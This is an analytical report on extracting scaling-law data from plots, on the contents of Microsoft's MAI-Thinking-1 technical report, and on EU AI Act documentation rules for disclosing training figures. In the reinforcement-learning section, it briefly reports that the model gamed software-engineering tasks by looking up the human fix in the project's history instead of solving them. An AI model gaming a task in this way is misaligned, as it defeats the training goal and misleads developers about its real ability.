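*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, June 2026) describes software that automates this kind of extraction. A plotting program places a data point at page position u = av + b, where v is the point's value (or its logarithm, on a logarithmic axis) and a and b are constants for that axis. The program places tick marks by the same rule, so the software solves for a and b from the ticks' positions and labels, then converts each dot's position back to its value.

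Precision depends partly on how many decimals the plotting program writes. Matplotlib, a very common one, writes the positions of dots in a PDF to ten decimal places, which is enough to recover a standard 32-bit number exactly if a and b are known. In the older EPS format, it writes only three. In practice, a and b usually limit precision more, because they come from the tick labels. Sun and Xiao expect three or four significant figures overall.

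The method was tested on figures whose data are public, without using those data during extraction. Values extracted from a plot by the Planck space telescope's team matched the released values to about one part in a billion. For the Keeling curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which is a line instead of separate dots, the error was about 0.05% of the range. Across a larger set of figures, the median error was about 0.09%.

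The software can also redraw the recovered data with the original program and compare the drawing instructions with those in the published figure. A match is strong evidence that the recovered numbers are the ones plotted, but the plotted numbers could still differ from the experiment's actual results.

Sun and Xiao then recovered 115 Chinchilla runs from a plot that shows loss on an axis, so they didn't have to estimate it from colour, the least precise step in Besiroglu's method. They got an exponent a of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, which agrees with the refit's 0.51 and 0.05. Errors in the 2024 extraction therefore can't explain the wide interval. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams used runs from the same set of experiments.

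### The Llama 3 plot

Meta's Llama 3 report has a similar plot, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered its runs with Besiroglu's method in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. Like Meta, they fitted a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, took its lowest point as the optimum, and fitted a line through these optima. They found that the best token count scales as compute to the power 0.5368, which rounds to the 0.537 that Meta reports.

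The exponent's third digit also explains most of the gap between the 16.55 trillion tokens Meta calculated for the 405B model and the 10.5 trillion given by its two-digit constants. With an exponent of 0.537, the law gives 15.8 trillion. Meta had truncated the exponent to 0.53 instead of rounding it to 0.54. If it also truncated the other constant to 0.29, the true value could be almost 0.30, which would close the remaining gap.

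The recovered runs also let Czech and colleagues test Meta's method. The curve of loss against model size isn't a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola can be in the wrong place, especially when the runs aren't centred on the best size. Meta's method overestimated the best token count by about 60% compared with fitting the whole loss formula directly. Correcting for this would lower the best ratio from 41 tokens per parameter to about 16, close to the 17 that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for the same budget. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the two developers used different data.

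Czech and colleagues estimate that the misallocation wasted 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilization. The dollar figure is probably too low, because it can be reproduced only with the H100's 8-bit peak speed, while Meta's reported utilization is relative to the 16-bit peak. At the same price, 6.5% of Meta's published 30.84 million chip-hours would cost $4.0 million.

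Two years after the correction, Czech and colleagues still used the rounded Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, in some of their simulations. They report that the parabola method is off by 4.1% even on perfect data generated from the published formula, when model sizes range from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. But that bias depends on the difference between α and β, which is 0.06 in the published formula and 0.02 in the refit, so it would be much smaller with the corrected formula.

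### Several laws for the same points

More than one law can fit the recovered runs. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the loss formula to four sets of runs, including 123 recovered from the Chinchilla paper and 133 from Meta's. For each set, they used the standard fitting method, then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. From those, they picked the two laws whose predictions differed most for a model trained with 300 times the compute of the largest run.

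The two laws' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Extrapolating that far is normal. Chinchilla used about 190 times the compute of the largest run in the recovered set, and Meta extrapolated by a factor of almost 4,000.

Some of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard method's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so some of the rival laws fitted better. Starting the search from more points generally narrowed the range. But better optimization doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with ten data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two laws whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum but whose compute predictions differed by a factor of 75. They had designed the example to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

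The ratio of tokens to parameters is more stable than these predictions of loss, but it is also uncertain. Besiroglu's team found their refit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Czech and colleagues judged Meta's method against a direct fit that is also only one of many matching the recovered runs, so their 6.5% is less certain than it looks.

Reading the plots more precisely wouldn't help much, because two of the four datasets didn't come from plots and were also ambiguous. To choose between the laws, an outsider would need results from larger training runs, which the original developers didn't have either when they made their predictions.

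## MAI-Thinking-1: what a full technical report contains that its totals do not

In June 2026, Microsoft published a 109-page technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it had trained from scratch. The report covers data, settings, training stages and failures as well as the usual totals. A reader can therefore work out what the totals alone imply and compare the result with the rest of the report.

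MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters and 1 trillion in total. Its training used 30 trillion pretraining tokens and 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, in a run of 510 hours. Microsoft gives the length of the run only indirectly, by reporting 90.0% goodput and 51 hours of overhead, which means the overhead was a tenth of the run.

### What the five figures give

- Compute: 6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
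- Tokens per active parameter: (3 × 10¹³) / (3.5 × 10¹⁰) = 857
- Sparsity ratio: 1 trillion / 35 billion = 29
- Capacity of the hardware: 8,192 × 510 hours × 3,600 × 2,500 trillion FLOP/s = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Utilization: 17%

| Quantity | From the five figures | From the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting attention |
| Tokens per active parameter | 857 | 865 |
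| Sparsity ratio | 29 | 28 overall, 64 within the expert layers |
| Utilization over the whole run | 17% | 18% (about 20% MFU × 90% goodput) |

The calculated figures are close to the reported ones. Some of the differences come from rounding, since the exact counts are 34.7 billion active parameters and 962 billion in total. Attention adds only about 8% to the compute, because 65 of the model's 78 attention layers cover just the last 512 tokens and the other 13 cover the full 16,384-token context. Dividing the 17% by goodput and adding the compute for attention gives 20%, the MFU that Microsoft reports. This agreement is a useful check because Microsoft calculates MFU from the time per step, while the 510 hours come from its record of overhead.

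An outsider who lacked the token count and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 72 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the true number. That is the same kind of overestimate as for Beam and Llama 4.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 857 tokens per active parameter, about four to nine times what it considers compute-optimal for the model's sparse architecture (roughly 100 to 200). Someone who had only the totals could compare 857 with Chinchilla's 20 and conclude that the model was overtrained 43-fold. Microsoft AI chose the higher ratio to get a compact model for heavy use, as an outsider would have guessed.

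### Same totals, better model

To choose between designs, Microsoft trains a "scaling ladder", a family of models from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters in which the number of layers determines all the other dimensions. It tests each proposed change at several sizes, because many improvements shrink as models grow. It fits a curve to the baseline's loss at each level of compute, then calculates an efficiency gain for the new design:

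$$f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E, \qquad \text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

Here C′ and L′ are the new design's compute and loss, and f⁻¹(L′) is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute. Microsoft can also use training time instead of compute, which accounts for how efficiently each design runs on the chips.

Microsoft alternates dense layers with very sparse ones that use 8 of 512 experts, although the model's sparsity ratio of 28 suggests the more common design, with experts in nearly every layer. When Microsoft compared the two layouts at the same ratio of total to active parameters, the common one needed about the same compute to reach a given loss but 22 to 37% more training time. A rival who copied only the parameter counts could easily have chosen the slower layout.

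Versions 2, 3 and 4 of the model each had 600 to 611 billion parameters, of which 23 billion were active, so 6ND gives the same compute for all three at the same number of tokens. But version 4 had an efficiency gain of 1.69 over version 2, meaning that version 2 would have needed 69% more compute to match it. Between those versions, Microsoft removed the cap on how many tokens each expert could take and replaced 192 experts with 512 smaller ones, among other changes.

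### What a competent team could guess

The next table sorts the report's contents by the six levels of recipe knowledge. The middle column lists what a team could guess from published research and common practice.

| Level | From the totals | Guessable | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A few percent more for attention | 3.55 trillion further tokens in mid-training |
| Allocation | 857 tokens per active parameter | Overtraining for cheap use | Dense layers between the sparse ones |
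| Hardware efficiency | 17% over elapsed time | Goodput near 90% | More than 20 software optimizations |
| Optimizer settings | Nothing | AdamW, falling learning rate | Dropout of 0.15 |
| Data content | Nothing | A lot of code and science | 55% code, mathematics repeated 5.3 times |
| Training method | Nothing | Mid-training, then reinforcement learning | Three specialist models merged into one |

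Architecture can often be guessed because developers copy one another. Microsoft took its pattern of five short-range attention layers per full-range layer from Google's Gemma 3, and Beam uses the same pattern with the same 512-token window.

With some luck, an outsider who knew the context length might well have guessed the batch size. Microsoft trained on about 134 million tokens per step, which is what 8,192 chips would process if each handled one sequence of 16,384 tokens. But assuming one sequence per chip would have given twice the actual batch size for Beam, which had half a sequence per chip, and a figure 7.5 times too low for DeepSeek-V3.

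Published scaling laws can give worse estimates than guesses. Reflection AI's learning-rate law, scaled from Beam's settings to Microsoft's token count and batch size, gives a peak of about 1.2 × 10⁻³, almost six times the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that Microsoft used. The calculation leaves out the law's correction for model size, but Microsoft's model has only one and a half times as many active parameters as Beam, so size is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The law's other constants probably don't carry over to Microsoft's setup.

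Some of Microsoft's settings go against common practice. During pretraining, it randomly switches off 15% of each layer's output, a technique called dropout, and says it knows of no standard practice of using that much. It also lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak rather than the hundredth it considers more common, because the higher final rate gave better results after reinforcement learning. A rival that tuned pretraining without also testing the results after reinforcement learning would have had no reason to discover this.

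### Data, and an expensive surprise

Microsoft's crawler collected about 1.2 trillion web pages. Filters for policy violations, adult content and blocked sites left 794 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 423 billion, and removing near-copies left 190 billion, of which 73.4 billion were in English. For its general web text, Microsoft then discarded the lowest-scoring 70% of these and applied further rules, which left about 4.6 billion, or one in sixteen of the English pages.

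The run used 30 trillion tokens from a pool of 29.2 trillion unique tokens, so the average token appeared 1.03 times. That average gives almost no information about the mixture, because repetition varied widely by source. The run used the mathematics text 5.3 times and the code 2.2 times, but only about half of the general web text and 6% of the remaining multilingual text.

To choose the mixture, Microsoft trained several thousand small models and scored each on private tests, with half the weight on code. This assumes that the better of two mixtures at small scale is also better at large scale. In an earlier generation of the model, that assumption failed. One mixture had extra science text and the other was about half code. The science mixture scored higher on a test of science problems at small scale. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using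 about 20 trillion tokens, and partway through training the code mixture overtook the science one on the same test.

Microsoft's hypothesis is that two of the science sources contained many near-duplicates, and that their lack of variety may have mattered more to a larger model. These sources made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. By the 6ND approximation, the two large runs together used 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 88% as much as the final pretraining run. The final model's totals include none of this compute.

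Mid-training, a later stage on selected data, raised the share of science and mathematics from 21% to 35% and lengthened the context in two steps to 262,144 tokens. Microsoft also limited how often it repeated sources the model had begun to memorize. To detect memorization, it measured how much of the recent improvement in loss on each source came from tokens the model already predicted with more than 99% confidence, and it set stricter limits on sources where that share was high.

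### Reinforcement learning and the failures along the way

Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning: one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then taught a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

Microsoft trains on 128 answers to each question, using a variant of the method DeepSeek used for R1. To save compute, it first generates 16 answers and drops the question if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are right. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question for R1-Zero, so teams using closely related methods can differ eightfold on a number outsiders need to estimate compute.

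Keeping this process stable for thousands of steps was a central difficulty. If the model's choices become too uniform, it stops finding new solutions, and if they become too random, training can collapse. Microsoft therefore limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, loosening the limit when choices become too uniform and tightening it when they become too random.

Runs still collapsed, especially early on, often because the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities. Restarting from a checkpoint before the collapse often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps earlier. The fix was to collect about a million reasoning traces from the failed run, train a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them and continue from there. Traces from several strong checkpoints worked better than those from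 only the last one, perhaps because they were more varied.

Microsoft built the software-engineering tasks from real bug fixes on GitHub, and the model sometimes searched a project's stored history for the human solution instead of solving the task. So Microsoft had to remove every later change from each copy of a project, while keeping the earlier history because using it is a legitimate skill.

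Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, describes similar trouble in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Its SmolLM3 model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which gives 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That figure does not show that the team restarted a run after 1 trillion tokens, or that it had to find a subtle bug in the code that splits the model's calculations across chips. Hugging Face also warns that promising results from small experiments sometimes disappear at scale, as Microsoft found with its data mixtures. Scientific papers from arXiv can also make small models worse, even though they look like excellent training data.

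### Similar ratios, different recipes

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee AI and two partner companies trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares it with MAI-Base-1, the pretrained model behind Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Arcee's model took about a fifth of Microsoft's compute, but the two have nearly the same sparsity ratio and both are heavily overtrained.

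| | MAI-Base-1 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity ratio | 28 | 31 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 865 | 1,308 |
| Final batch size | 134 million tokens | 134 million tokens |
| Warm-up | about 12 billion tokens | about 201 billion tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon for most layers |
| AI-generated pretraining text | None by choice | Over 8 trillion tokens generated |
| Attention | 5 local layers per global one | 3 local layers per global one |
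| Experts used per token | 8 of 512, in every second layer | 4 of 256 plus a shared one, in 54 of 60 layers |

The most important difference is probably in how the developers treated AI-generated text. Microsoft tried to keep it out of pretraining because it wanted the model to learn from human knowledge instead of imitating other models. Arcee's partner DatologyAI had language models rewrite good web pages and code in new formats and styles. The token counts don't show this difference. Neither report compares the two approaches directly, so readers can't tell which is better.

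Trinity's early runs became unstable because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, didn't settle. The standard method corrects an overused or underused expert by a fixed amount at every step, so it keeps overshooting. Sirovatka and colleagues replaced this with a correction that shrinks as the imbalance does. With about 15% of training left, they also changed how the software mixed documents, because they worried that long documents were spreading over too many consecutive batches. Step-to-step variation in the loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data mixture changed at the same time.

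### How much would the totals help a rival?

One view is that ratios and efficiency figures spare a rival expensive experiments. OpenAI seems to have held a similar view when it cited competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's size and training compute. Hugging Face argues more broadly for starting from a proven design, because the team inherits years of testing, while "starting fresh means rediscovering every problem yourself". It notes that Kimi K2 began from DeepSeek-V3's architecture and Qwen's first models from Llama's.

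Trinity's team borrowed in the same way. It checked the scale of its starting parameters against DeepSeek-V3's, roughly followed MiniMax in enlarging the batch, and found one of its scaling factors in the released files for xAI's Grok models. These details came from reports, code and configuration files, and nobody could have calculated them from parameter counts and chip-hours.

The opposing view is that the ratios are common knowledge and the hard part is data, methods and tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Hugging Face also supports much of this view. It calls data curation "by far the most influential aspect" of training apart from how fast a team can iterate, and argues that a team training a model every quarter will improve much faster than one training every year. *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a commentary on Microsoft's report,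 similarly values the report as an R&D manual that reveals the "engineering taste" of leading labs. Microsoft published its totals and most of its settings but withheld the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing "competitive reasons" as well as privacy, legal and safety ones.

Microsoft's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much compute a rival could save by copying its sparsity ratio. Microsoft chose the ratio by training a ladder of models of increasing size for each of three expert counts. If each ladder had four sizes up to 2.6 billion active parameters, as in its test of layouts, and used 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, all three took at most 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of the main run. A rival who copied the ratio instead of running the test would therefore save very little. A rival who would otherwise have skipped the test could gain more, since models with 256 experts needed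 about 19% more compute than models with 512 to reach the same loss. But similar ratios were already public in 2025, from Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b.

By comparison, Microsoft gained a factor of 1.69 while the parameter counts barely changed. It used nearly as much compute as the final run to learn that its small-scale data tests could be misleading. The comparison is uneven, because the 1.69 combines many changes and Microsoft took several of the ideas from other developers' papers. Still, the evidence suggests that, for a team that already reads those papers, the recoverable part of the recipe is worth much less than the rest.

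Utilization may be an exception. When Microsoft adopted version 4's smaller experts, MFU fell from 22% to 16%, and its engineers had to rework the software to raise it to 20%. A rival at 10% on the same chips could halve its training time by reaching 20%. Knowing that Microsoft had done so would give the rival a good reason to keep trying, but it couldn't learn from the figure which bottleneck to fix.

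The importance of tacit skill is harder to judge, because the people who describe it are mostly those who have it. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, which suggests published tools and methods now supply much of what people once had to learn from experience. Arcee got some of the remaining skill from partners. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data, and Prime Intellect managed the chips. A company that can hire such specialists has less need to reconstruct a competitor's recipe.

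## The EU documentation form: choosing how precisely to disclose

Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek chose which totals to publish. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to record most of these totals, and a standard form specifies who may see each one and how precise it must be.

The form comes with the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) lists three recipients: the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models; national authorities, which oversee AI products in their own countries, including those that run on another company's model; and downstream developers, the companies that build products that run on other companies' models.

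### Who gets which figure

The table shows the precision that the *Model Documentation Form* requires for each recipient.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
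| Training time | Days and chip-days, one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The boundaries between the size bands are 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Downstream developers also learn the model's maximum input length, the kinds of data used to train it and roughly how the model's developer processed that data.

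Everyone who receives the information has to protect trade secrets and guard against cyberattacks. The AI Office gets its figures only on request, and it has to state a legal basis and a purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the Office. Downstream developers get their part without asking. They can request more if they need it to use the model or comply with the Act, and the provider normally has to supply it within 14 days. Free and open-source models are exempt from the form unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

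### Tokens from size and compute

If Meta had filled in the form for Llama 3.1 405B, an official could have calculated its training tokens as D = C/(6N), because the model is dense.

| Recipient | Parameters | Compute | Tokens that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15.1T to 15.8T |
| National authority | 100B to 500B | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3T to 167T |
| National authority, with open weights | 405B | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.1T to 41T |
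| Downstream developer | 100B to 500B | Nothing | No estimate |

The true number was 15.6 trillion tokens. From values given to two significant figures, the AI Office could estimate it to within 3%. In the worst case, when both values begin with 1.0, the error is about 10%. The national authority's range is 50-fold, because the size band is fivefold and an order of magnitude is tenfold. The top band, for models above 1 trillion parameters, has no upper limit, so for those models the authority could calculate only a maximum number of tokens.

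Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so reporting the count as a range hides nothing. All the remaining uncertainty in the third row comes from the compute figure.

These ranges assume that developers round compute down to a power of ten, though the form doesn't specify this. If Meta had rounded to the nearest power on a logarithmic scale, it would have reported 10²⁶. An official who expected rounding down would have looked for a run at least 2.6 times as large as the real one.

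Mixture-of-experts models cause a worse problem, because the form records total parameters and the equation uses active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, a national authority that used the size band of 500 billion to 1 trillion would calculate between 0.2 and 3.3 trillion training tokens, but the true number was 14.8 trillion.

The form gives the AI Office the token count, so the Office doesn't need to derive it. For a dense model, the Office can use the equation to check whether the three figures agree. For a sparse model, it can calculate the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens give 37 billion, which is correct.

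### Two precise figures undo the blurring

National authorities see size and compute only roughly, but they can get two related figures with much greater precision.

One is the compute for a sample task. The form gives generating 100,000 tokens as an example, and developers must describe the task they chose. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for this task. An official could divide that by 200,000 to get the model's 405 billion parameters to within 1%, without using the size band.

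The same official would know the number of training tokens to one significant figure, 2 × 10¹³, which means between 15 and 25 trillion. Together with the parameter count, that puts training compute between 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is less than twofold, although the form was supposed to leave a tenfold range.

For a sparse model, outsiders can work out the number of active parameters from the sample task and bound the total using the size band. For DeepSeek-V3, this would put the sparsity ratio between roughly 14 and 27, a far narrower range than they can infer from a closed model's price and factual recall.

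A footnote in the form gives the reason for requiring this figure. The Act requires developers to document energy use, but the energy a model uses in service also depends on the hardware and software that run it. The form therefore requires a figure that depends only on the model, and the simplest such figure is nearly proportional to the active parameter count. A developer could obscure the link by measuring chip time instead of counting operations, since an official would then have to guess the utilization.

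Training energy is the other precise figure. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 draws about 1,376 watts, including its share of server and cooling power, so Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 42,000 megawatt-hours. Dividing that energy by the power per chip gives 30.5 million chip-hours. Assuming 13 to 50% utilization, a range wide enough to include Beam's, those hours give 1.4 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fourfold spread that is again narrower than the form is meant to reveal.

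This calculation requires knowing the chip type and whether the energy figure includes cooling. But the form also tells national authorities how the developer measured energy. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that developers who don't know their energy use may estimate it from computational resources. A developer who does that and explains the method has supplied most of the information needed to convert between the two.

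This doesn't make the form dangerous, since officials must keep the figures confidential and might never request all of them. But an authority that requested energy use one year and data size the next could combine the answers. The AI Office handles every request, so it could prevent this by tracking what each authority already has.

### Classified compilations

Pieces of information can reveal more together than they do separately. Courts debated this "mosaic effect" in cases about government records, and the U.S. government has long had a rule for it. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that the separate items don't. That association or relationship must also meet the usual standard for classification, so an official has to be able to describe the damage that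 disclosing it could cause to national security.

Parameters and compute would easily meet the first condition, because together they reveal the token count. Meeting the second would require a separate argument about harm. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it wouldn't normally apply to a company's own figures.

Its remedy would also work badly for AI developers. An agency can restrict access to a document that combines unclassified items, but once a developer has published its parameter count in a model card and its compute in a blog post, anyone can combine them. The developer has to consider what the two figures reveal together before it publishes the second.

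### Hiding cells in a statistical table

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish business data. A hypothetical revenue table, for example, might include only one brewery in the north.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Breweries | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 55 | 120 |

If the office hides only the 25, readers can recover it by subtracting 35 from 60. Hiding the 35 as well doesn't help, because readers can still subtract 40 from 65 in the northern column. Every row and column with a hidden number needs a second hidden number, which in this table means hiding all four inner cells. Statisticians call the extra deletions complementary suppression.

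The office then checks how much readers can still work out. Revenue can't be negative here, so the brewery's must lie between 5 and 60. If that range were too narrow, the office would have to hide more cells or different ones.

Some offices also consider what particular readers already know. Suppose three firms in one cell earn 60, 30 and 5, for a published total of 95. The second firm can subtract its own 30 and conclude that the largest earns at most 65, which is within 9% of the actual figure. An office that wants to prevent estimates within, say, 15% would withhold the total.

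AI developers have a similar problem with their suppliers. A cloud company that rents out the chips already knows how many chip-hours and how much energy the training used. If the developer announces its parameter count, the cloud company can estimate the number of training tokens more accurately than the public can.

### A rule for figures that share an equation

Logarithms turn the compute equation into a sum, so it works like a row of the table with C as the total:

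$$\log C = \log 6 + \log N + \log D$$

If an equation connects three quantities, withholding one protects it only if the developer also withholds or blurs a second. The amount of protection is easy to calculate:

$$\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}} \times \frac{N_{\max}}{N_{\min}}$$

For the national authority, the product is 10 × 5 = 50. For an open-weight model, the second factor is 1, so all the protection has to come from compute.

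The rule has to hold for every equation that contains the hidden quantity, as with the table's rows and columns. The EU form satisfies it for C = 6ND if officials use only the size band, the token count and the order of magnitude of compute, but fails once they add the sample task or the energy. To keep training compute uncertain by a factor of ten, the form would have to make both of those less precise too.

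The rule also explains why the token count of gpt-oss stayed uncertain. Outsiders knew the parameters and the chip-hours, but not the utilization or which training stages the hours covered. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned those two missing facts in a conference talk, outsiders could calculate the token count to within a few percent.

The protection can be weaker than the formula implies, because readers can use common practice to guess values such as a typical utilization or a round batch size. Comparisons can also reveal a figure. If a developer says its new model was trained on "three times as much data" as an older one, and the old count is public, readers can calculate the new one.

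Statistical offices have an easier job in one respect, because they produce all the tables themselves and can check every sum before publication. An AI developer can't control leaks, suppliers' announcements or new ways of estimating a model's size.

### The public summary

A separate rule requires developers, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of their training data. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has only three bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It requires more detail about sources:

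- the names of large public datasets
- the developer's web crawlers, the dates they ran, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for smaller companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower)
- whether the developer used licensed data, other private datasets or data from its users
- which AI models generated synthetic training data

The template doesn't require developers to disclose the mixture, but readers can use its definition of "large" to put an upper limit on how much public data a developer used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a summary lists a text dataset of 100 billion tokens as large, the developer's public text must total less than 100 billion / 0.03, or about 3.3 trillion tokens. Developers can prevent this inference by voluntarily listing smaller datasets too.

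The size bands reveal very little. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, a comparison of 11 summaries from July 2026, lists six in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, but also Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Scout, trained on 40 trillion, would be in the same band. Answers about sources varied more. OpenAI, Meta and xAI said they used all six kinds of data in the template, while the image company Bria reported only licensed data.

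### Practice in late 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's documentation requirements, but can do so another way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, some developers of the most advanced models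 had to explain their security and how they reduce risks. More than 30 companies, including some that hadn't published a summary, got questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Publication of summaries has improved since December 2025, when Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful ones for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August 2026, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80. Another 46 models apparently lacked one, including gpt-oss, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

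The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). One summary from the French company Pleias got an A+ for both. Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both.

### The critics' case and the replies

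In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab complained mainly that the summaries were vague, incomplete and hard to find. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could check which pages they meant. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped.

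Some critics object to the template itself. Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and rightsholders think the EU's rules for general-purpose AI give them too little information to exercise their rights. *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, acknowledges "significant shortcomings" but calls the template the best available chance to see what leading models train on.

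The Commission replies that the law requires a summary, which should be comprehensive but not technically detailed. It also says it weighed the public's interest against trade secrets. It describes the template as a minimum, and developers may publish more.

That reply is a better defense of the size bands than of the missing websites. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures needs the domain list, which the template already requires. An exact token count wouldn't help her. The domain list might also help competitors more than the confidential totals, since data selection is among the hardest parts of a recipe to reconstruct. But the list doesn't include the filters, the share of each source or the number of repeats.

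### What blurring costs

Coarse figures make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Epoch AI could test DeepSeek's cost claim because DeepSeek had published precise totals. If the public had known only that V3's compute was between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported chip-hours would have implied utilization anywhere from 11% to 105% of the 16-bit peak, a range that covers inefficient, ordinary and impossible runs.

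Disclosing the figures only to regulators would avoid some of this loss. The AI Office can request a model's size, tokens, compute, chip-days and energy, a more complete set than outsiders usually get. It could check the figures for contradictions without revealing them to competitors. It could then publish only the result, for example that a company's cost and compute claims agree to within 10%.

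This depends on the Office asking for the figures and having the staff to check them. It also means relying on one institution to notice mistakes. DeepMind's faulty scaling-law coefficients went uncorrected for two years until outside researchers extracted the data from a plot, which they could not have done if the data had been only in a confidential filing.

Voluntary publication also leaves large gaps. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental information, including energy use, so even an imprecise figure from them would add information.

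### When mosaic arguments go too far

A developer could use the mosaic effect to justify withholding everything. David Pozen criticized American agencies for making unfalsifiable claims, and his objection would then apply to the developer too. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI didn't say which of its reasons for secrecy applied to each fact it withheld.

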